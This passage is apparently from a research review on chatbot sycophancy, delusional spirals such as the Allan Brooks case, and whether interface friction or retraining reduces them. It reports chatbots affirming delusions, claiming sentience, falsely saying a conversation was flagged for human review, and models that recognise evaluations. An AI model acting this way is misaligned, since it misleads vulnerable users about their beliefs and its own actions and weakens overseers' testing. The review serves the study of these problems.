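The rule is meant for users who, for example, wrongly think antibiotics will cure a cold. An objection has a good chance of helping them because there are only two possible answers and the evidence is easy to find. Objections are less useful when there are many possible answers. Someone who wrongly blames their headaches on new glasses could hear good reasons to doubt that explanation without getting any closer to the real cause. The contradicting chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle had a similar problem because it disputed only the participant's stated guess.

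Whether a chatbot that contradicts everything helps a user in distress depends on what they say. If they write that they are worthless, it will reassure them, but if they then write that they have decided to see a doctor, it will argue against going. Llama 2 responded similarly when researchers experimented with instructing language models to be hostile, telling one researcher that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea". Someone in distress may also take even an accurate objection as a rejection.

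A better rule, as with warning labels, would be for the chatbot to object only when an independent answer conflicts with the user's opinion. The user who is right about antibiotics would then hear far fewer objections, and an objection would again be evidence of a possible mistake. The rule would do little for the user in distress, who doesn't mainly need to find out whether a belief is correct.

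### Three weeks with agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of these styles in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States, using chatbots built on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second language model pass removed any leftover validation. The challenging version, used in the last two studies, questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

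| Study | Participants | What it compared | Main results (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Support people want from someone close or from AI | They wanted more emotional support (0.77) and validation (0.64) from people |
| 2 | 391 | One conversation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot | The sycophantic one gave more emotional support (0.54) and validation (0.73), but not significantly more useful information |
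| 3 | 592 | The same | After the sycophantic one, people expected to need more effort to feel understood by someone close (0.18) and felt they had talked about the problem enough (0.26) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | Compared with the neutral one, the sycophantic one came closer to friends and family as a source of advice (0.19), and people were less satisfied with their social lives (0.20) |
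| 5 | 500 | A short conversation with each of the three | 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one |

In the three-week study, participants with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics involved possibly unwise things that people had done or were considering, such as refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep. On a seven-point scale, participants' preference for asking friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points weaker with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 with the sycophantic version and 5.70 with the neutral one. Participants did not spend significantly less time with other people.

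These effects are small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support was likely to matter. Still, they came from a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, yet participants felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks.

The study provides less evidence on whether challenge helps. People felt more certain of their views after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than after talking with the neutral one. Emotional well-being did not differ among the three. The main analysis compared the other conditions with the sycophantic one but did not compare the challenging chatbot with the neutral one, so it can't show whether arguing with users achieves more than merely withholding agreement.

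Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,099 people, that compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Earlier studies of quarrels by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two sets of experiments measured different things, but this result makes it more likely that some of the large differences in the earlier studies came from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

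In the final study, participants had three turns with each chatbot, in random order and without labels. Those who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering people a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. That seems right, although 45.4% chose one of the two non-sycophantic chatbots. Three turns are also too few to show which style people would stay with.

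### Antagonistic AI and consent

If most people prefer agreement, designers have to decide whether to challenge them anyway. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) propose AI systems that deliberately oppose, criticize or even insult their users, but only with consent. They distinguish three types of antagonism: adversarial, in which the AI is the user's opponent in a contest; argumentative, in which it opposes the user's ideas; and personal, in which it attacks the user's behavior, appearance or character. Only the argumentative type has an obvious use against sycophancy.

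Cai and colleagues based the proposal on their own trials with hostile chatbots and a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented such systems. One of the researchers still uses "Debbie Downer", a prompt that makes a chatbot harshly criticize every idea, and finds it helpful for brainstorming. The team did not test whether antagonism improves decisions. When they had GPT-4 attack a draft of their paper, one of its main criticisms was the lack of evidence for any benefits.

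For consent, Cai and colleagues require that users choose antagonism after a thorough briefing, control how strong it is, and have an emergency stop available at all times. The antagonism must also stay within what users agreed to, so someone who wants harsh criticism of their ideas has not agreed to attacks on their identity. They also say designers should explain the purpose of the antagonism and check whether the user is psychologically ready for it, because the same treatment can help a person one day and hurt them the next. Automatic mood detection could get this wrong, so they recommend asking users directly.

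Consent makes antagonism more acceptable, but as with other optional friction, the people who most need a challenge are unlikely to ask for one. Users could agree in advance, while calm, to have their later ideas challenged, but the emergency stop would let them end the challenge as soon as it became uncomfortable. Removing the stop would make the challenge harder to avoid, but it would also trap a user who was in real distress.

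The evidence on whether challenging people's beliefs entrenches them is mixed, but most of it suggests that challenge makes people more open to change. The worry is that people who have to defend an opinion may become more attached to it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by using a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or stayed balanced. Those with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, although they trusted it less. Disagreeable chatbots also made people's views less extreme and less certain in the political experiments that Hedrih describes.

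A chatbot's tone may affect how people respond to disagreement. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Tanprasert and others in which a persuasive chatbot encouraged people to reflect, while a combative one led them to strengthen their counterarguments. A change of opinion also isn't necessarily a correction, because a chatbot that opposes everyone can talk people out of true beliefs as well as false ones.

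There is better evidence that challenge drives people away. In the political experiments, participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some participants called a challenging chatbot "snarky" or "rude", and one found it strange that the chatbot questioned their decision not to vote. Some felt guilty and uncomfortable instead of reflecting. In *Artificial Sweeteners*, Winecoff (2025) supports antagonistic AI but warns that people may stop using a chatbot that constantly starts arguments. She also wants clinicians and patients to help design any version meant for people with mental health concerns.

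People who leave a challenging chatbot can easily find an agreeable one, and may then hear no objections. Most of these experiments can't show how often that would happen, because the researchers assigned each participant a chatbot and paid them to finish the conversation.

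## Whether friction can interrupt a belief spiral

Unlike most participants in these experiments, people in a belief spiral have often talked to a chatbot for weeks, and they may be certain of something absurd before anyone thinks to interrupt them. Researchers' knowledge of spirals comes from records of conversations that went wrong, a mathematical model, and tests with simulated users.

### Chat logs from 19 people

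*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reportedly suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

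The researchers defined 28 kinds of behavior and used a language model to find them in the logs. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of chatbot messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures are hard to interpret because the category includes summaries of what the user had said, which can be harmless.

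The logs contain 4,761 conversations, which averaged about 82 messages, but half had 14 or fewer. A spiral can therefore stretch across many short conversations, and a break reminder based only on the length of the current conversation would miss much of it.

Moore and colleagues found these people through a survey about harm from chatbots, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists, so they are far from a random sample. The researchers also left out logs with no apparent evidence of delusions. Where they could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, which was known for flattery. The logs show what happens during a spiral, but to learn how common spirals are or what sets them off, researchers would also need logs from people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Logs from people who started to spiral and then stopped would be the most useful for designing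 friction.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, Santa Clara University reports. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, but an unknown number of them would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from the same project to estimate how much each delusional message raises the odds of another one later. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies, but the effect halved in less than one chatbot turn. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages on its later ones was weaker at first but took about 2.5 turns to halve. Added up over whole conversations, this effect was the largest of the four measured in the study.

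The estimates show which messages predict which others, but they do not establish causation. The language model that labeled each message was also given the three messages before it, which could make neighboring labels too similar. If the result holds, an interruption aimed only at the user leaves much of the problem in place, because the chatbot's earlier messages remain when the conversation resumes.

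### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula and that the world's fate depended on what he did next. Their conversations totaled about 300 hours over about three weeks.

Brooks repeatedly asked the chatbot for confirmation, including whether it was just hyping him up. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that it reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. Designed friction is supposed to prompt this kind of question, but asking didn't help Brooks because he asked the chatbot that had misled him, in a conversation full of its earlier praise.

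Brooks finally escaped his belief spiral with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Nolan (2025) in the Chinese edition of *Fortune*. Of the cases in the records, this comes closest to an independent answer interrupting a spiral. But it is only one case, and Brooks may already have been doubting the discovery when he turned to Gemini.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler writes that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report its own behavior to OpenAI, it replied that it was escalating the conversation and had flagged it for human review. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him, followed by a generic message about hallucination.

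Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features, regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly, and staffing support teams properly. Honesty about features matters for friction because a false message about human review looks to the user like a working safeguard. A report button with a confirmation from ordinary software rather than the language model would avoid this.

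Adler also tested whether software could have detected the problem. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* reports that Adler ran classifiers developed by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on 200 messages from the case, and that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's responses. An interface could use such classifiers to decide when to interrupt. But a test on a known spiral doesn't show how often they would flag harmless conversations.

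A detector for belief spirals could easily raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 0.07% of users are in a spiral, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Only about 6% of flagged users would then be in a spiral. That might be acceptable if flagged users are offered a second opinion, but not if they lose access to the chatbot.

OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, such as by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

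### A mathematical model of a spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, reduced a spiral to a few rules that a computer can simulate. In their example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. In the model, the truth is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

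1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their confidence in it. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply gives one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The symbol π stands for the chance that a reply is sycophantic.
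4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. For this user, a fact suggesting danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines really are dangerous (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. A fact suggesting safety divides them by 1.5. If the user has seen *n* more facts for danger than for safety, then:

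odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1.5ⁿ

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user becomes at least 99% sure of a falsehood, here that vaccines are dangerous. The user is 98.9% sure with *n* = 11 and 99.2% sure with *n* = 12, so only the second meets the threshold. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

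Each reply affects what the user is likely to say next, so small early differences grow. From the same starting point, some simulated users became almost certain of the truth and others almost certain of the falsehood, although the chatbot had no goal of persuading them of either.

The simulations covered two remedies. In one, the chatbot states only true facts but still chooses the one that suits the user. In the other, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. The table compares the rate of catastrophic spirals with the rate for a fully impartial chatbot.

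| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot states only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive user** | Higher at every level of sycophancy, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Also higher from π = 0.1, but less so |
| **Informed user** | Much lower than for naive users, but still above the impartial rate from π = 0.1 to 0.5 | Lower than for naive users, but above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 |

Both remedies reduced the risk, but even together they did not remove it. For informed users, the truthful chatbot was more dangerous than the one that could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because its sycophancy is harder to detect. A chatbot that can invent facts may agree with the user every time, which soon looks suspicious. A truthful one sometimes has only unwelcome facts to report, which makes it look impartial.

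In the paper, a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals in naive users, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at every level above zero. Hiding the user's opinion from a chatbot would therefore remove the extra harm from sycophancy but not the harm from invented facts.

The risk for informed users is small in absolute terms. They understand the chatbot's strategy perfectly and are unsure only of its level of sycophancy, π. If such a user starts at 50%, probability theory limits the chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user considers possible. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a small increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users, which is fair. But few real people could work out from a chatbot's replies how far to discount them, as the informed user does.

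They also describe their ideal reasoners as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The bound holds only for people with no other source of information, because the simulated users can't ask a friend or read a book as real users can.

### Testing the devices in the model

The paper simulates only two remedies, but its settings allow rough calculations for others. The figures below come from those calculations and do not appear in the paper.

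A naive user might keep voicing the false belief to a chatbot that states only truths but always picks the one that suits the user. This chatbot can support the falsehood in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds, because it fails only when both facts favor the truth. An impartial chatbot would support the falsehood in 40% of rounds. One step in the table is the effect of a single fact, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5.

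| Device | Effect on the evidence | Average movement per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.28 steps toward the falsehood |
| Pause | None, unless the user finds outside evidence | 0.28 steps toward the falsehood |
| Confidence score for each fact | None, because every fact is true | 0.28 steps toward the falsehood |
| Warning label | None, but the user may give replies less weight | Depends on how the user discounts |
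| One independent fact next to the reply | Adds a fact chosen without the user's opinion | 0.08 steps toward the falsehood |
| Two independent facts next to the reply | Adds two such facts | 0.12 steps toward the truth |
| Independent fact instead of the reply | Removes the selection | 0.20 steps toward the truth |
| Both of the chatbot's facts | Removes the selection and adds a fact | 0.40 steps toward the truth |
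| Chatbot that always contradicts, truthfully | Reverses the selection | 0.68 steps toward the truth |

The contradicting chatbot does best here only because the user is wrong. If the user voiced the truth, the chatbot would push them 0.28 steps per round toward the falsehood. A naive user who talked only to this chatbot would tend to hover around 70% confidence in the truth, because it would argue against the truth whenever they voiced it.

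A single independent fact isn't enough to offset the selected one, which supports including more than one alternative answer in a panel. Showing both facts works better still, but it is hard to imitate because real chatbots don't start with a list of two facts. A sycophantic chatbot asked to present both sides could also choose a weak argument for the side the user dislikes.

A label helps only if the user discounts the chatbot's replies in the right way. A user who gives every reply half its normal weight still moves toward the falsehood, at half the speed. A perfect reasoner who knew the chatbot's method would move toward the truth, because they would weigh supporting and opposing facts differently. A supporting fact would multiply the odds of the falsehood by only 1.31, since the chatbot was looking for one. An opposing fact would divide them by 2.25, since it would mean the chatbot had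 looked for support and found none. A banner saying that a chatbot may agree too readily doesn't explain how to weigh its replies this way, and the experiment on warning labels leaves it unclear whether such banners reduce the replies' influence at all.

The calculations also suggest that friction works best early. An undecided user states the truth half the time, and the chatbot then moves them toward it. On average, users move toward the falsehood only once they are about 71% sure of it, a point they pass after seeing three more facts for it than against it. Without friction, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with fewer than 1% if the interface showed both facts from the beginning.

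A user who is 99.2% sure of a false belief would need 60 impartial facts on average to get back to 50%, even if the chatbot said nothing more during the pause. Each fact moves them only 0.2 steps toward the truth. But a single finding that is 100 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true would lower their confidence to about 56%. A pause is therefore more useful if the interface suggests a decisive test, such as showing a supposed mathematical discovery to a mathematician.

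### Corrections that fade

Interfaces could also try to correct the chatbot mid-conversation, for example by adding a hidden instruction to be honest. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested this with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a version of Qwen, though most tests used only Haiku.

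Luthra tried telling the model to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own behavior partway through. Each time, the model openly disagreed with the simulated user, but it went back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user returned to the original subject. The model criticized the same claims correctly when it received them on their own, so it didn't lack the necessary knowledge. Removing the emotional content from the conversation made no clear difference, but that test was small and used a single model.

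Luthra's best explanation is that the model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. Luthra did not test this explanation, but it fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's delusional messages tend to lead to more of them.

If corrections fade like this, a one-off prompt could do harm. The user would see the chatbot raise doubts and then return to its earlier view, which could make the idea seem to have withstood criticism. The interface would have to repeat the correction or keep it on the screen, where later conversation couldn't displace it.

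Asking a model to consider the user's state of mind may not help either. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) found that asking models to assess a user's distress backfired. The models' failures were associated with accepting the user's delusional premises. A prompt about distress may lead a model to comfort the user when it also needs to question the premise.

Long conversations don't make every model worse. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested five models on a simulated delusion that reality is a computer simulation, comparing their responses at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns. According to 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on. A long history may give these models more evidence that something is wrong. How quickly a correction fades probably depends on the model, so a designer would have to test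 each one.

Luthra's results support checking a claim in a fresh conversation, as the panel of alternative answers does. The interface would have to control what goes into the new conversation, because users can copy in material from the old one. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants used rituals and coded messages to transfer "their" chatbot's memory to new sessions. One had the chatbot write a text to preserve its personality and pasted it into conversation after conversation.

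A good critique may still fail to persuade. Psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence, and Mehta and colleagues note that directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Gemini helped Brooks, but someone convinced that their chatbot is sentient may take another model's criticism as an attack on a friend. A fresh-conversation check would probably work better before a belief becomes fixed.

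### What the model leaves out

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, found that delusion-related language increased over the course of conversations between chatbots and some simulated users, but not those in a control group. Simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for people in a spiral, however, because a simulated user that is itself a language model may drift into delusional language for the same reasons the chatbot does.

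Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out emotion, loneliness and illness, and its users always respond to evidence as they should. The researchers acknowledge that it covers only belief, although people in spirals often also spend too much time with the chatbot and withdraw from others. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who cut ties with his family and took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling, whereas an ideal reasoner with the same suspicion would have become more cautious.

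These omissions could make a pause look better or worse than it is. An isolated user may have nobody to supply outside evidence during a break. But *"AI Psychosis" in Context* lists sleep disruption among the circumstances in which AI-associated delusions have arisen. A break that gets someone to sleep might help even if it brings no new evidence, and the model can't represent that effect.

No published trial appears to have tested any of these devices on people in a spiral. The pilot protocol in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, compares regular reminders of reality, a single safety instruction at the start, and no intervention. But its users are nine synthetic personas, so it can't show whether a person would change their mind. Moore and colleagues' proposal to have crisis responders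 join flagged conversations is also untested. They suggest it because many of their participants had repeated crises, and a crisis line number may not be enough for everyone.

Mehta and colleagues say that it would be unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behavior in a controlled experiment on delusions. This is clearly true of assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, but less clearly true of adding a fresh-conversation check for randomly chosen users while everyone else keeps the ordinary product. Such a trial would have to be very large. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, finding 1,000 of them would mean monitoring about 1.4 million people, which only the companies that run the chatbots could do.

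## Changing the interface or changing the model

The companies that could run such a trial could also change the chatbot itself. If training removed sycophancy, nobody would need a pause or a second answer to protect them from it. The case for friction therefore rests on four premises:

1. Training will leave some sycophancy in the models people use.
2. Friction reduces the harm that remains.
3. Users will put up with the cost.
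4. Companies will keep the friction in place.

The rival view is that sycophancy is a product defect, that the company that trained the model should fix it, and that friction makes users do that work instead.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that training can accidentally add sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

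In reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no supporting measurements.

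OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' response. Afterward it promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over bad behavior even when user metrics looked good.

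OpenAI reversed the worst of the sycophancy within days without adding friction, so the episode doesn't prove that the problem is permanent. It is better evidence about incentives, because user ratings helped a flattering model reach the public and would probably also weigh against a feature that slows people down.

### How sycophantic the models of 2026 are

Companies' own reports give only a partial answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card (a report on safety tests) for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may run such tests without publishing them. The card covers emotional reliance, which OpenAI tested with simulated conversations designed to provoke bad responses. GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with company policy 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that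 Astra, released in September, improved on Sol in this respect. These results don't show whether either model is sycophantic, because a model could discourage emotional dependence and still praise a hopeless business plan.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A company that trains against flattery has to watch for this opposite fault.

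Models can also recognize some tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. If a model flatters less when it suspects a test, it will flatter users more than its score indicates, but these audits don't establish that models do this.

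Independent tests keep finding sycophancy, but the amount depends on the model and the measure. In Botas and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5's confidence barely followed the user's, unlike GLM-5.2's. Yet every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favored the user's leaning. Both results can hold because a chatbot can state each fact with steady confidence and still select the facts that suit the user.

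In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. On three sets of two-choice questions, it chose the answer the user favored between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They also gave it 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. In 24.6% of these, it told both sides they were not in the wrong.

Current models are still somewhat sycophantic after training. The differences between models suggest that companies could reduce sycophancy much further, at least on some measures.

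### Training a model to be warm

Companies may also be making their chatbots more sycophantic by making them friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had the replies in real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style meant to keep the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, then compared each with its original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

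The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four sets of questions was between 4.9 and 8.6.) The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

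Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but the average increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Three models trained on a cold, direct version of the same conversations performed about as well as their originals or better.

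An earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also tested a system prompt meant to make two of the models warmer. The effect was smaller and less consistent, but errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other when users stated false beliefs.

The study doesn't show that warmth and error are inseparable. The five models date from 2024, and their extra training rewarded only the warmer style. A company could reward warmth and accuracy together, and the best current models may already combine them better.

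### What remains for friction to do

Even if some sycophancy remains, the case for friction depends on friction reducing the harm that sycophancy does, and this premise has the weakest support. Researchers have tested most of the devices only on AI systems whose errors were unrelated to the user's opinion, and they have not yet tested the independent answer with people.

Friction also becomes less worthwhile as models improve. Suppose reading a second answer takes 20 seconds and always exposes any mistake the chatbot has echoed. If the chatbot echoes a mistake in one conversation out of ten, users spend 200 seconds for each mistake exposed. If training cuts the rate to one in a hundred, they spend 2,000 seconds. Better training makes it more important to save friction for high-stakes conversations.

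### What users think of a less agreeable chatbot

Naveed and Fain used system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An objective version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, while staying respectful. A mildly sycophantic version put support first but could gently raise concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

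They tested all four versions on neutral questions and on questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day workweek, with one version. Another 198 wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from their assigned version.

| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed an opinion rating | Discussions that lowered confidence | Gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
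|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

A few paragraphs of instructions raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points without reducing the model's knowledge. However, the simulated user was always wrong, so a model that rejected every correction would also have done well. Rejecting valid corrections is a risk, since the reasoning versions of GPT-5 in Lopez and colleagues' study rejected most of them.

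People liked the objective version least. After statistical adjustment, they rated it 0.78 points below the default for respect and 0.64 points below for satisfaction on five-point scales. It also scored significantly lower than both sycophantic versions on these two measures, and lower than the default on trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three measures.

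The objective version had little measurable benefit to offset those ratings. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails, as graded by another language model. People lost confidence more often with the objective version than with the default, but the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

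Accuracy could matter little in these tasks, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and the emails were easy. Naveed and Fain also point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the study can't show that people would choose a wrong answer over a right one. Their prompts changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to agree. If people disliked the manner, a more tactful version might close much of the gap.

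The experiment tested a changed model with no added friction, so users' tolerance is a problem for changing the model as well as for adding friction. Friction takes users' time, and some people in Chen and Gero's writing task found ways around it. But it doesn't have to be constant, whereas a model's manner affects every reply.

### Competition between products

A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer affirming replies, which also suggests this risk. But people seem to gain nothing from chatbots that are more agreeable than current ones. If that holds in the market, competition will tend to keep sycophancy near its present level rather than increase it.

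Low ratings don't always make people leave. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants with the objective chatbot exchanged about as many messages as the others. But the participants were paid, each used only one version, and they had no rival app to open. It is unknown whether people would return to an objective chatbot after it had saved them from an expensive mistake.

Companies keep some mild friction. OpenAI's August and September 2026 system cards both list encouraging teenagers to take breaks as a safeguard. But a company gives up little by showing a reminder that people can dismiss, so this is poor evidence that companies would keep stronger friction.

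Rules could help because they apply to competitors at once, so no company loses users by going first. California's three-hour reminder shows the limits of requiring a feature before anyone knows whether it works. A more useful rule might require companies to publish results from a common sycophancy test, run by outsiders on the product people actually use. Customers could then compare how sycophantic chatbots are, which is hard to notice in conversation.

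Defaults matter because many people never open the settings. A company could generate an independent answer by default when a question concerns health, money or a serious accusation, and let users close it. Starting with the objective version and letting people choose a softer one would also protect more users than the reverse.

User-chosen settings are the easiest option for companies to accept. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But someone looking for backing will probably choose the agreeable setting. The results on warm system prompts also suggest that a setting presented as a choice of tone could make the chatbot less accurate. Companies should test the accuracy of each personality they offer and tell users if it makes more mistakes.

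### Who should bear the burden

In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Luria (2025) argues that companies should remove the illusion of personality from their products, including well-timed "hmms" and claims to have feelings. Luria thinks disclosure isn't enough because most people already know they are talking to a machine and respond to it socially anyway. The experiments on AI labels support that point. They offer less support for removing the illusion of personality, since a chatbot without human mannerisms could still agree with everyone, and a machine-like tone did not reduce the influence of affirming replies.

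The argument about burden is stronger when it concerns training. The company chooses the reward signals, can test a model on thousands of prompts, and earns money from the product. Friction requires effort from each user in every conversation, and in Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, people who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most clearly. Someone in a belief spiral is even less able to do the checking.

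This is a good objection to features that demand effort, such as long prompts or repeated confirmations. It applies less to an independent answer, which the user only has to read while the company pays for the extra computing. It is also incomplete, because training can't supply some information, such as the other side of a family quarrel. An interface that prompts the user to find that out is useful even with a model that never flatters.

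### How the two approaches compare

| | Changing the model | Changing the interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Every product that uses the model, unless its developer adds instructions that undo the change | Only the products that include the feature |
| **Cost** | Training and testing, and perhaps lower user ratings | Users' time, and extra computing for independent answers |
| **Ease of testing** | Fast and automated, but models may recognize tests | Slower, because it needs people, but companies can assign the feature at random |
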